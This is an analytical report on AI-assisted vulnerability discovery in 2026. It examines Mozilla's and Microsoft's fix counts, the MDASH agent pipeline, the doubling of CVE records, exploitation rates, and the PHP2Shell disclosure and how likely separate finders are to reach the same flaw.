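Mozilla was more open about where its April fixes came from. It fixed 423 security bugs in that month's releases, and its breakdown allows a rough estimate of the share that AI found. The estimate is rough because Mozilla says only that the three middle groups in the breakdown were about equal in size and totaled 111 bugs.

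| How the bug was found | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Mozilla's agents with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

Mozilla's agents thus found about 345 of the 423 bugs, or 82%. The share found by AI may be higher, because people outside Mozilla also use language models.

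Mozilla's rules also affect which findings count as internal and which as outside. Outside researchers had begun to report flaws just before Mozilla's own tools caught them, so Mozilla now gives its automated methods seven days to find an issue. An outsider who reports the flaw within that time may presumably miss a reward, and the flaw may end up in a collective record.

### The earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6

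Firefox 148 fixed 22 security bugs found with Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic points out that Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many. That ratio is correct for the two releases but is a poor comparison of the models.

Opus's 22 vulnerabilities came from a two-week engagement, according to VPN Central's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150*. Anthropic's researchers, working from outside Mozilla, supplied the first findings. By the time Mythos arrived, Mozilla had its own system running on many machines, and Mozilla credits the increase to better techniques as well as better models. Opus's total is also probably higher than 22. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) mentions dozens more vulnerabilities that its team found and fixed in later updates, probably with the same model, since Mozilla's first experiments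 with its own agents used Opus 4.6. A fair test would run both models through the same system on the same version of Firefox. Mozilla says swapping models is trivial, so it could run this test, but its posts contain no such result.

The monthly totals fit a gradual improvement followed by a jump. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Firefox 149.0.2, 150.0.1 and 150.0.2 also included fixes for bugs found with Mythos, but Mozilla gives no separate count for those releases. In May, its agents were still searching selected files and functions. The next step was to have them check every code change as developers made it.

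### Microsoft's monthly totals

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Microsoft's *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026) lists 219 CVE records. Later totals come from *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), by the security company Qualys, and *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026), by the news site The Stack. For October, Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reported a total larger than Microsoft's for any earlier full year.

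| Month in 2026 | Flaws fixed | Another count |
|---|---|---|
| June | 219 | |
| July | 570 | more than 630 |
| August | 400 | |
| September | 974 | nearly 1,000 |
| October | more than 1,400 | |

These totals cover far more than Windows. June's list, for example, includes a flaw in Nuance PowerScribe, which doctors use to dictate reports. The totals also include flaws that outsiders reported, whether or not they used AI.

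The two July figures differ by at least a tenth, so the people counting must have used different rules. Microsoft's browser, Edge, is based on Google's Chromium, and one possible cause is that some people count Chromium's flaws as Microsoft's while others leave them out. Cyber Daily (2026) found that Microsoft had apparently published no desktop browser advisories in the days before the August and September releases, so the choice should matter little in those months.

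Microsoft credits language models for the growth. The timing supports this, since the totals rose after much stronger models became available in the spring, and it is hard to think of another cause for a more than sixfold rise in four months. In May Anthropic quoted Microsoft as expecting the number of patches to "continue trending larger for some time".

Microsoft has itemised far fewer flaws. *Defense at AI speed* (2026) lists 16 that its engineers found with an AI system called MDASH, four of them critical. It presents all 16 as part of the May release, but its detailed accounts of two give April as the patch date, so at most 14 belong to May. Microsoft's monthly totals have no breakdown like Mozilla's. Language models may well account for most of October's 1,400 flaws, but nobody outside Microsoft can calculate the share. The totals also don't separate flaws that Microsoft's own agents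 found from those that outsiders found with AI.

Microsoft gave each of the 16 flaws its own CVE number. Under Mozilla's system, all 16 might have shared one record.

### How MDASH works

Microsoft's Autonomous Code Security team built MDASH, a system that runs more than 100 specialised agents in five stages. Several of the team's members had belonged to Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

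It begins by indexing the source code and studying past changes to work out where an attacker could get in. In the picture viewer, this would be the code that reads files. Agents called auditors then examine that code and list suspected flaws with the evidence for each. An auditor might list the missing check on captions, but also mistakenly list the overflow in the border code.

Next, agents called debaters argue for and against each candidate. They ask whether outside data can reach the faulty code and whether an attacker could gain anything from it. A good debater would find the earlier limit on border widths and rule out the border candidate. If a debater can't refute a candidate, MDASH gives that candidate more weight. Microsoft uses a leading model for the hardest reasoning, smaller and cheaper models for much of the debating, and a second leading model as an independent check. Using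 different models should catch some mistakes that Anthropic's method would miss, because Anthropic has another copy of the same model review each report. Models from different companies may still make some of the same mistakes.

MDASH then merges candidates that have the same cause, such as those that a single patch would fix. The viewer's caption flaw would become one finding even if both opening a file and drawing a thumbnail could trigger it. In the last stage, an agent writes an input that should trigger the flaw and runs the program on it, using AddressSanitizer for C or C++ code. Some kinds of flaw can't be tested this way, so MDASH can report a finding without a proof of concept.

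Engineers can add plugins that supply knowledge a general model lacks. Microsoft wrote one for CLFS, a Windows component that handles log files. The plugin builds log files valid enough to pass the early checks and reach the suspect code. Microsoft says its developers see validated findings as alerts in the tools they already use.

One flaw MDASH found was in a Windows service that sets up encrypted connections. The service copied its record of an incoming message, including the address of a separate block of memory, and then released that memory twice, once when it finished with each copy. The mistake spanned six source files. The best clue was another place in the same program where a programmer had handled such a copy correctly. Someone without the source code could hardly have compared the two.

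Microsoft tested the system on flaws it already knew about:

| Test | Flaws present | Flaws found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A practice driver with planted flaws | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| CLFS, past cases from five years | 28 | 27 | 96% |
| Windows' main networking component, past cases from five years | 7 | 7 | 100% |

Microsoft uses the practice driver in job interviews and has never published it, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. MDASH also raised no false alarms on it. But someone wrote its flaws for candidates to find, and there are only 21 of them.

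The past cases are a better test in one way, because they are real flaws, but Microsoft warns that they don't predict how many future flaws the system will find. Seven cases is an especially small sample. A system that finds two-thirds of such flaws would find all seven by luck about 6% of the time (0.67⁷ ≈ 0.06). Microsoft also designed its agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, and it doesn't say whether it excluded these 35 cases. People had already found all 35, so the test doesn't show whether the system can find flaws that everyone has missed.

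### The open-source pilot of November 2026

Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub later tried MDASH on other people's software, so outsiders had to judge the results. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot that turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. All six receive money from a GitHub fund for open-source security.

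*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, describes how the findings were filtered. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model made the first scan, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the remaining findings by hand, confirmed that the problems were real and worked out fixes before anyone contacted the maintainers.

Neither account gives the number of findings that each filter removed, but the staff time allows a guess. The researchers spent about two days on each project. If all seven worked eight hours on both days, they spent 672 hours on the six projects, or nearly seven hours for each of the 99 reports. "Thousands" of raw findings means at least 2,000, which would leave no more than about 20 minutes for each, too little time to reproduce a flaw and design a fix. So the researchers probably saw only a small part of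 the raw findings, and deduplication or automatic filtering removed most of the rest. Some of the discarded findings may have been real.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws (56%). Users could install 14 of those fixes in a new release. The number of rejected reports is not public, so the other 44 may include rejected reports as well as repairs still under way.

This fix rate is much higher than the 12% in Anthropic's open-source programme at the start of November. However, the pilot was far smaller, and its maintainers received proposed solutions that people had checked. One ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding an ordinary security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, the six projects' maintainers would have needed 1,000 to 2,000 hours to read 2,000 raw findings. The pilot moved the sorting to Microsoft and GitHub,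 which can pay people to do it, but a Netty maintainer said that repairs still depend on maintainers' limited time.

### Whether more fixes mean safer software

Mozilla ends its announcement of the 271 bugs by declaring that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all. Any one version of Firefox must contain a limited number of flaws, but nobody knows how many. Fixing 423 security bugs removed 42% of the total if Firefox had 1,000 at the start of April, but 4% if it had 10,000. Developers also add new code all the time. Mozilla warns in a footnote that programs written with more help from AI could become too complicated for people to understand, and that flaws might then become harder to find as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

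A fall in the number of discoveries would be some evidence that flaws are running out, but Lbath and colleagues call it an open question whether they are. Earlier research found no clear decline in discoveries in mature software, though it did find one in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. However, Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD that had survived for 27 years, so the decline may have meant only that people had found most of the flaws their methods could detect.

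Firefox has not reached such a decline either. Outsiders reported 41 bugs in April, more than Mozilla used to fix in a month from all sources. They clearly still had flaws to find during Mozilla's largest search, though they also have better tools than before, so the higher count doesn't mean that Firefox is getting worse.

Some of the fixes will also have failed. If the 7% failure rate from the study of 4,080 security fixes held here, about 30 of Mozilla's 423 April fixes and nearly 100 of Microsoft's 1,400 in October would have left part of the flaw in place. That study came before the present surge, and the rate could now be higher because teams are hurrying, or lower because agents can test the patches. Even a fix that works can create a risk until users install it, because attackers can compare the old and new code to learn where the flaw was. Lbath and colleagues cite warnings from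 AI companies that attacks could follow fixes within hours.

The agents' failed attempts to escape Firefox's sandbox are better evidence of improvement than the number of fixes. In earlier years, several researchers had escaped the sandbox by tampering with the templates from which objects in the browser's JavaScript code inherit their behaviour. Mozilla then changed the design so that code can't normally alter those templates, rather than repairing each bug separately. When its engineers read the agents' logs in 2026, they found many attempts to escape by this route, which the new design had stopped and which the count of 271 therefore doesn't include.

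## The doubling of CVE records in 2026

Many of the flaws that Microsoft and other companies fix end up in the international CVE list. The list took until 2018 to reach 100,000 entries (Rapid7, *CVE 100K*, 2018). Between January and mid-November 2026, it gained roughly another 100,000. Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI. This explanation is much harder to check than the growth itself.

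### What Lbath and colleagues measured

Lbath and colleagues used a snapshot of the CVE list from 31 October 2026, with 304,028 records published since 2018. Three of the six authors work at NIST, whose vulnerability database builds on these records. From each record they extracted the issuer, the type of flaw, the severity score and any credit to a finder. A CVE record doesn't show when a programmer made the mistake, when the vendor heard of it or when attacks began, so they took those dates from software release histories, disclosure programmes and catalogues of known attacks. Some results therefore cover only a small part of the list.

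| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records published, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 | The whole list |
| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 in the full year | 2,290 in ten months | The whole list, though most records name no tool |
| Share rated high or critical | 46% | 56% from July to October | Records with a severity score |
| High or critical flaws at least ten years old | | 6 to 11 times as many a month, July to October | Most Linux kernel records, 2 to 3% of others |
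| Share of credits that went to first-time finders | 51% | 70% | The 43% of 2026 records that name a finder |

The monthly total nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The number of records rose for every type of flaw, and about two-thirds of the largest issuers published more than before. But about 33,000 of the 50,111 extra records, or two-thirds, came from six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Google's Chrome browser, and Microsoft. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update alone, according to Carrier Management (2026).

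The US database had recorded 45,207 flaws by 27 July, so about half of the ten-month total arrived in the last three months. In June, FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast 66,000 records for the whole year (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026), but the list had reached 72,800 by the end of September.

Other counts differ a little. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), VulnCheck counted 100,222 records on 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. VulnCheck had given a total of 93,450 four days before its 13 November count. To grow that much in four days, the list would have needed about 1,700 new records a day, against an average of 547 a day in October, so VulnCheck's two totals probably follow different rules or have different cut-off dates. By all of these counts, the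 total had about doubled.

### How much of the increase names an AI system

Records naming an AI system rose from 268 to 2,290. This increase of 2,022 is 4.0% of the 50,111 extra records. The first count covers twelve months and the second only ten, so comparing ten months of each would give a slightly higher share, but no more than 4.6%.

The true share must be larger because few people record the tool they used. More than half of the 2026 records credit no finder, and the rest usually name a person or a company. To reduce this problem, Lbath and colleagues also counted records that name the operator of an AI system or appear in lists published by AI companies and vendors. They still missed flaws found by people who used a model and didn't mention it. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026), a reporter with no coding experience describes finding a flaw in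 a WordPress plugin in six hours with two free AI models. The flaw received a CVE number. If its record credits only Otto, it looks the same as the record of a flaw found without AI.

AI findings are even harder to count from vendors' own records. Microsoft credits language models for the growth in its monthly totals but doesn't mark which flaws the models found. Mozilla grouped hundreds of Firefox bugs into three CVE records, so the CVE list can understate the number of AI findings even when it credits them correctly.

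The 4% is only roughly a lower limit on what AI systems found, because it may include flaws that people at the companies running those systems found by hand. It is a weaker guide to how many flaws were found only because of AI, since someone might have found some of them that year anyway.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing". Half of the 89,749 records would be nearly 20 times the number that name AI. AI could have found that many, since people rarely name the tools they use, but VulnCheck has a stronger basis for its count of records than for this estimate of their cause.

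The share of records naming an AI system stayed between 2.4 and 2.8% in every quarter of 2026, which does not fit easily with the simplest version of Bressers's explanation. If flaws found without AI had stayed at January's level of at most 4,302 a month, and AI accounted for all the growth since, AI would have found at least three-quarters of October's records. That would be far more than its share in January, unless AI was already finding most flaws then. People may mention their tools less often now that everyone uses them, or AI may already have been finding many of the flaws at the start of the year. Otherwise, something besides AI must have added a good part of the growth.

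### Other reasons for more records

The number of CVE records was already growing before 2026, and rose 21% in 2025, according to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. Another 21% rise would have added about 8,300 records in the first ten months of 2026, or 17% of the actual increase. AI may have contributed to the earlier growth too, so this estimate may include some growth due to AI.

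Issuers have also added records for old flaws. GitHub and VulnCheck both expanded their cataloguing to flaws that had never had a record, which Help Net Security says inflates the totals. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 06/02/2026* (2026) includes an identifier dated 2018 among the records it examined. A record published in 2026 for a flaw described in 2018 raises the total without any new discovery. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a summary of the FIRST forecast, also attributes the rise to issuers clearing their backlogs and open-source projects receiving serious attention for the first time. The forecasters knew about all this in June and still expected far fewer records than the list had by September, so these causes would have had to speed up sharply over the summer to explain the difference.

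GitHub issues CVE numbers for many open-source projects. It received almost 4,000 requests for them in May, nearly ten times as many as a year earlier, according to its *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026). GitHub granted between 91 and 94% of requests throughout the surge. At that rate, May's requests would lead to about 3,700 CVE numbers, compared with the 2,903 records GitHub published in all of 2025.

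GitHub takes the steady rate as a sign that the requests have not become worse. This is some evidence that the surge isn't mostly rubbish, but a flaw can get a CVE number without anyone having reproduced it. GitHub also asks people not to request a number unless they intend to publish, which suggests that some numbers may never lead to a published record.

Part of GitHub's increase comes from its own services. More than 1.7 million repositories now let outsiders report flaws privately through the site. Private reports rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. GitHub doesn't give the number of participating repositories in January, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise came from more repositories accepting private reports and how much from people submitting more of them. But a more than fivefold rise in about four months looks too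 abrupt for gradual adoption alone to explain.

The surge also created a backlog. GitHub's staff check advisories for its reviewed database by hand, matching each flaw to the right package and versions. They published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May, more than five times the usual number, but a meaningful share still waited several weeks. The month an advisory appears in that database may therefore depend as much on how fast the staff work as on when the flaw was discovered.

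One person's habits can change a project's total. In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, Catanzaro (2026) writes that flaw reports for the Linux desktop project GNOME led to 37 CVE records in 2024, 97 in 2025, and 141 in 2026 up to the end of September. Catanzaro calls AI the primary cause of the increase but adds that maintainers have also become better at flagging security problems. The records exist only because Catanzaro requested them. Catanzaro has now stopped doing so and expects the number to fall drastically, whether or not GNOME's code has fewer flaws.

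Catanzaro's figures for WebKitGTK, a Linux version of the browser engine WebKit, show how CVE totals can count some flaws more than once and omit others. WebKitGTK's records rose from 66 in 2025 to 305 in 2026, entirely because of AI analysis of Skia and ANGLE, two graphics libraries bundled with it. Other software uses those libraries too, so adding up the totals of several projects may count the same flaw repeatedly. Without the two libraries, WebKitGTK had 21 records, although its developers had made far more security fixes than usual. Apple, which leads WebKit's development, generally requests CVE numbers for flaws found by outsiders but seldom for those found by its own developers.

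The Linux kernel team assigns CVE numbers much more freely. A forum thread titled *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* quotes its policy of being "overly cautious" and assigning numbers to any bug fix it identifies, because almost any kernel bug might be exploitable. The team already did this in 2025, so the policy alone can't explain the increase. But under this policy, if AI tools lead kernel developers to fix more bugs, many of the fixes will become CVE records even if nobody has shown how to exploit the bugs.

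Lbath and colleagues found that vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own software as a year earlier. From 2019 to 2025, that number had never grown by a factor of more than 1.3. Third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, published only 1.6 times as many records as a year earlier. Lbath and colleagues suggest that the owners of code have gained the most from AI, since they always had access to the code and have only now sped up. Vendors could also produce this pattern by numbering flaws they used to repair quietly, though it would be odd if many large vendors had started doing so in the same few months.

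AI probably caused most of the increase. The timing fits, the growth spans companies with little else in common, and developers such as Catanzaro who watched the reports arrive give the same explanation. But this evidence is circumstantial, and the CVE records don't support a specific figure for AI's share.

### More finders, most of them new

CVE records that credit a finder listed 10,326 different finders from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025. Finders who had not been credited in any earlier record since 2018 received 70% of the 2026 credits. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025 before rising in 2026.

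The number of records with a credit rose by a factor of 2.1. If the number of credits rose by the same factor, credits to newcomers nearly tripled, while credits to established finders grew by about 30%. Established finders therefore account for a small part of the growth, even though they also have access to AI.

AI may be the reason that these people can report anything, so "more reporters" is a poor alternative to AI as an explanation. For example, one of the models Otto used suggested which kind of software to examine and explained unfamiliar terms. The flaw Otto reported, in a plugin that runs on more than 40,000 sites, would let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to a website. A third party validated the flaw within 24 hours of receiving the report.

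The count of newcomers is probably somewhat too high. Lbath and colleagues count each credited name as a separate identity, so an experienced researcher who changes employer or uses a new alias can look like a first-time finder. But this would have affected earlier years equally, so it doesn't obviously explain the jump from 51% to 70%.

### Severity and age

The share of severe records (those rated high or critical) could rise just because issuers that usually give high scores published more records. Lbath and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using the 2025 mix of issuers for every period. Before the surge, the adjusted share rose four points a year, from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025. For July to October 2026 it was 57%, eleven points higher than in 2025.

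Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports, by contrast, that the share of critical flaws has roughly halved. Both findings can be true. Suppose that 10 of every 100 flaws were once critical and 36 were high-rated, and that 5 are now critical and 51 are high-rated. The critical share has halved, but the combined share has risen from 46% to 56%. People can therefore cite a correct percentage to argue either that the new flaws are worse or that they are milder.

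Throughout 2026, records naming an AI system were severe about as often as other records from the same issuers. But those other records may include many flaws that AI found without being credited. If so, the comparison is largely between credited and uncredited AI findings, and is weak evidence about whether AI finds worse or milder flaws than people do.

Lbath and colleagues measured a flaw's age as the time from the release that introduced it to its fix. Between July and October 2026, the monthly number of severe flaws at least ten years old was 6 to 11 times the 2025 figure. The range covers separate results for the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases. This increase mostly reflected the overall growth in records. The share of old flaws among the dated records rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points, so AI tools haven't simply shifted to finding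 old flaws.

Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has searched existing code. Lbath and colleagues found no sign of this in the code they could date. Their finding is weak evidence about software other than the kernel, because they could date only 2 to 3% of the records outside it.

### Times to fix and to attack

More reports could overwhelm vendors and slow their fixes. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, the median time from report to fix in 2026 stayed within its usual range of 96 to 119 days. But the latest quarter had a median of 148 days, the highest in the series and beyond the programme's 120-day deadline. The data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixes, so the increase may be due to chance, but it may also be the first sign of strain on vendors.

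These figures would show a slowdown late because the sample includes only flaws that have been fixed. If a vendor takes four months to fix a flaw reported in October 2026, the flaw won't appear until February 2027. The programme's vendors also work under a deadline, so its results may not apply to volunteer maintainers with a backlog of reports.

Chrome has become slightly faster at handling reports from outsiders. The median time fell from 50 days in 2020 to 2023 to 44 days in 2025, and ranged from 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that list an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. These reports may be easier for Chrome's developers to act on, or they may concern simpler or more urgent flaws.

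Attacks haven't clearly come sooner either. Among flaws that CISA added to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of the CVE record, the yearly median time from record to listing has stayed between 2 and 5 days since 2022. The share listed on or before the day the record appeared has ranged from 24 to 30%, with no trend. Lbath and colleagues included records only up to mid-July so that every flaw had time to be listed, which leaves out the months when the surge was largest.

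*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses VulnCheck's larger catalogue and reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. These medians are so much longer because they include flaws that were already years old when evidence of an attack appeared. They can also fall without attackers becoming faster. If the number of new flaws doubles and attackers choose among new and old flaws as before, new flaws make up a larger share of their targets and the median falls.

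The time until someone publishes exploit code is a less reliable measure, because many supposed exploits contain no such code. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, writes that this is the most common reason VulnCheck's reviewers reject a supposed exploit on GitHub. Many are AI-written descriptions or placeholders. Lbath and colleagues found a median of 5 days in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days in earlier years, but this doesn't necessarily mean that exploits now appear later.

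The unchanged times might mean that defenders are coping with more flaws at the same pace, or that attackers don't yet use AI on a large scale. Lbath and colleagues write that the records aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### What a steady 1.4% implies

In November 2026 VulnCheck described the share of flaws that attackers exploit as stable at about 1.4%. According to Garrity's report, VulnCheck calculated the figure for the first half of the year by dividing the 495 newly exploited flaws it learned of in those six months by the number of CVE records published in the same period.

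The 495 flaws are not a subset of those records, because many were published earlier and attackers only began using them, or observers only noticed the attacks, in 2026. VulnCheck's *Real World Exploit Report* (2026) counts 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, of which fewer than half had identifiers from that year. The 1.4% is therefore the number of newly exploited flaws divided by the number of new records, not the chance that attackers will use a given new flaw.

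The ratio was also "stable" only within 2026. It peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023. In the first half of 2026, there were 10% more newly exploited flaws than in the previous six months, but 45% more records. The ratio must therefore have fallen from about 1.8% in late 2025 (1.4 × 1.45 / 1.10) to 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

If the number of records grows and the exploited share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws grows too. If the ratio of exploited flaws to records was still 1.4% when VulnCheck's count passed 100,000, its catalogue had gained about 1,400 flaws since January, compared with 884 in all of 2025. About 900 of them would have come after June, or 200 a month, more than twice the rate in the first half of the year. The 1,400 total is inferred from the percentage, because the November statement did not include a count.

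The ratio also tends to fall when publication speeds up, because a new record is counted immediately, while evidence of an attack can take months or years to surface. Suppose attackers eventually use 20 of every 1,000 flaws, and observers learn of half the cases in the year of publication and half in the next. Suppose also that publication doubles after holding steady at 1,000 flaws a year.

| Year | Flaws published | Exploited flaws discovered, from this year | Exploited flaws discovered, from last year | Ratio |
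|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 / 1,000 = 2.0% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 30 / 2,000 = 1.5% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 20 | 20 | 40 / 2,000 = 2.0% |

In year 2 the new flaws look less dangerous, even though attackers are just as interested in them as before. The real fall from 1.8% to 1.4% could be partly misleading in the same way. Garrity agrees that it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up with publication.

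Early exploitation did not grow in his data. About 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 were known to be exploited within 31 days of publication, similar to 2024 and 2025, even though there were more flaws to exploit. The lag has little effect on this comparison because every group is tracked for the same 31 days.

Google's figures, by contrast, show exploitation rising. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's threat analysts counted 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by two-thirds. Google's count runs to August and Garrity's only to June, so exploitation may have picked up over the summer. The two companies also use different evidence, and Google's total is much smaller. The analysts think attackers are using AI more to study published patches and turn them into attacks than to discover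 new flaws. If so, AI can make a flaw more dangerous even when a person found and fixed it.

Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. He concludes that such flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited. Fourteen cases are too few to support much more than that, because they are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Many of the flaws had also been public for only a few months.

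### CISA's catalogue and VulnCheck's

Whether a flaw counts as exploited depends on who keeps the list. VulnCheck collects reports from many sources, and 79 of those sources were each the first to report at least one exploited flaw in the first half of 2026. Patchstack, which specialises in WordPress security, was first for 70 flaws, and CISA was first for 19.

VulnCheck also runs deliberately vulnerable machines on the internet to see what attackers try. These machines recorded attacks using 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA had added only 12 of those 61 to its catalogue. Attackers used two of the other 49, both in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, to steal login details and install cryptocurrency-mining software.

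The 61 flaws are only those used in attacks that happened to reach VulnCheck's machines, so they don't show that CISA misses four-fifths of all exploited flaws. CISA also lists a flaw only if users can take a clear action against it, which excludes some flaws however often they are attacked. But anyone who uses its catalogue to measure exploitation, as Lbath and colleagues do for the time to attack, will see only part of it. Website software accounted for a third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, many of them in WordPress plugins like the one Otto examined.

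VulnCheck has reasons to count generously. It sells data on exploited flaws and promotes its catalogue as more complete than CISA's. It is also one of the six issuers behind most of the growth in CVE records, and it issued the records for 34 of the 495 exploited flaws. An attack on one of VulnCheck's machines is good evidence that somebody is trying to use a flaw, but it doesn't show that any real user was harmed.

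## Disclosure when several finders reach the same flaw

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs more than 70% of websites by some estimates, released fixes for two critical flaws known together as PHP2Shell. Three parties had reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, according to Lbath and colleagues, and attempts to exploit it began before the private disclosure period ended.

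The timeline below comes mainly from that day's account by the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) and *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) both report this account.

| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices one of the two flaws, in how PHP manages memory. The security team cannot agree on a fix |
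| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif reports both flaws, and fixing them becomes the top priority |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers circulate online with a wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2 |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its proof of concept, then deletes it, but copies spread |
| 21 October, early | The software supplier Chainguard publishes packages containing the fix, according to the foundation |
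| 21 October, about 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes, a day earlier than planned |

The fix came 71 days after Calif's report, well within the customary 90, but by then the memory flaw had gone unfixed for about two years. The team had considered several repairs. One would have broken existing programs, another would have made it easier to knock sites offline, and a third would have required changes to thousands of third-party extensions. Nobody knew of a practical attack, and other problems seemed more urgent. Since PHP's own developer had found the flaw, no outside finder had set a deadline.

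Accounts differ on who found the PHP flaws in 2026. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that Calif discovered them through Patch the Planet, a programme that gives open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted security models, and that OpenAI and the security company Wiz later verified them. According to Greig, OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits also found the flaws in their own audits. The Hacker News names Wiz, Calif and OpenAI as the finders. If the others only checked Calif's result, they did not rediscover the flaws. Even if they all searched separately, some may have used the same models.

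According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI's position is that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. That may be true, but a person had already found one of the two flaws in 2024. The 2026 reports showed how much damage an attacker could do with that flaw.

The early attacks are harder to interpret. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) describes a surge in attempts as details leaked. Lbath and colleagues cite Amazon's threat researchers as reporting attempts before the official disclosure. If these began after the leak on 20 October, attackers were probably reacting to it, but earlier attempts would suggest that an attacker had found the flaw independently. The foundation examined several supposed exploits that circulated that evening and found none that worked, but someone with a working exploit would have had little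 reason to share it.

### The assumption that rediscovery is rare

Keeping a flaw secret until there is a fix makes sense if nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the US research institute RAND estimated that risk using a private collection of more than 200 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, for flaws that the software's makers did not know about. They estimated that other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of such flaws each year, which at a steady pace is about 1.4% in 90 days.

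This estimate leaves out anyone who found the same flaw and kept quiet. In *Taking Stock*, also from 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris instead used records of duplicate reports to study more than 4,300 flaws in software such as browsers and Android. They estimated that 15 to 20% of the flaws had at least two independent finders within a year. For Android alone, the figure was 20% within 90 days. Many people search such popular software, partly for bounties, so the rate for an obscure library could be much lower. Both studies also predate language-model agents.

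More recent evidence is mixed. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while the details were still secret, but gave no figures. Lang was supporting another developer's argument that such flaws "should be considered already publicly known", because anyone who asks a model a similar question should get a similar answer. But two similar agents in Doyensec's comparison, Aikido and XBOW, mostly reported different flaws. They shared only seven findings, which were 14% of Aikido's 49 and 23% of XBOW's 31.

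Even if each finder is unlikely to reach the same flaw, the chance that at least one does grows with the number of finders. Suppose somebody has privately reported the caption flaw in the invented picture viewer, and each other finder who searches the program has a 5% chance of reaching it within 90 days. Each then has a 95% chance of missing it. If ten finders work independently, the probability that they all miss it is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so the chance of at least one collision is about 40%. The last column assumes that the finders work at the same steady pace for only 30 days.

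| Other finders | Chance of a collision in 90 days | Chance of a collision in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 23% | 8% |
| 10 | 40% | 16% |
| 20 | 64% | 29% |
| 50 | 92% | 57% |

This calculation probably understates the risk, because it treats all flaws as equally hard to find, and a flaw that one finder has reported is more likely to be one that others can find too. Suppose that half of the viewer's flaws are easy, with a 10% chance per finder, and that nobody can find the other half. The average chance is still 5%. But the flaw that somebody has just reported must be an easy one, so the chance that at least one of ten others finds it is 1 − 0.90¹⁰ = 65%.

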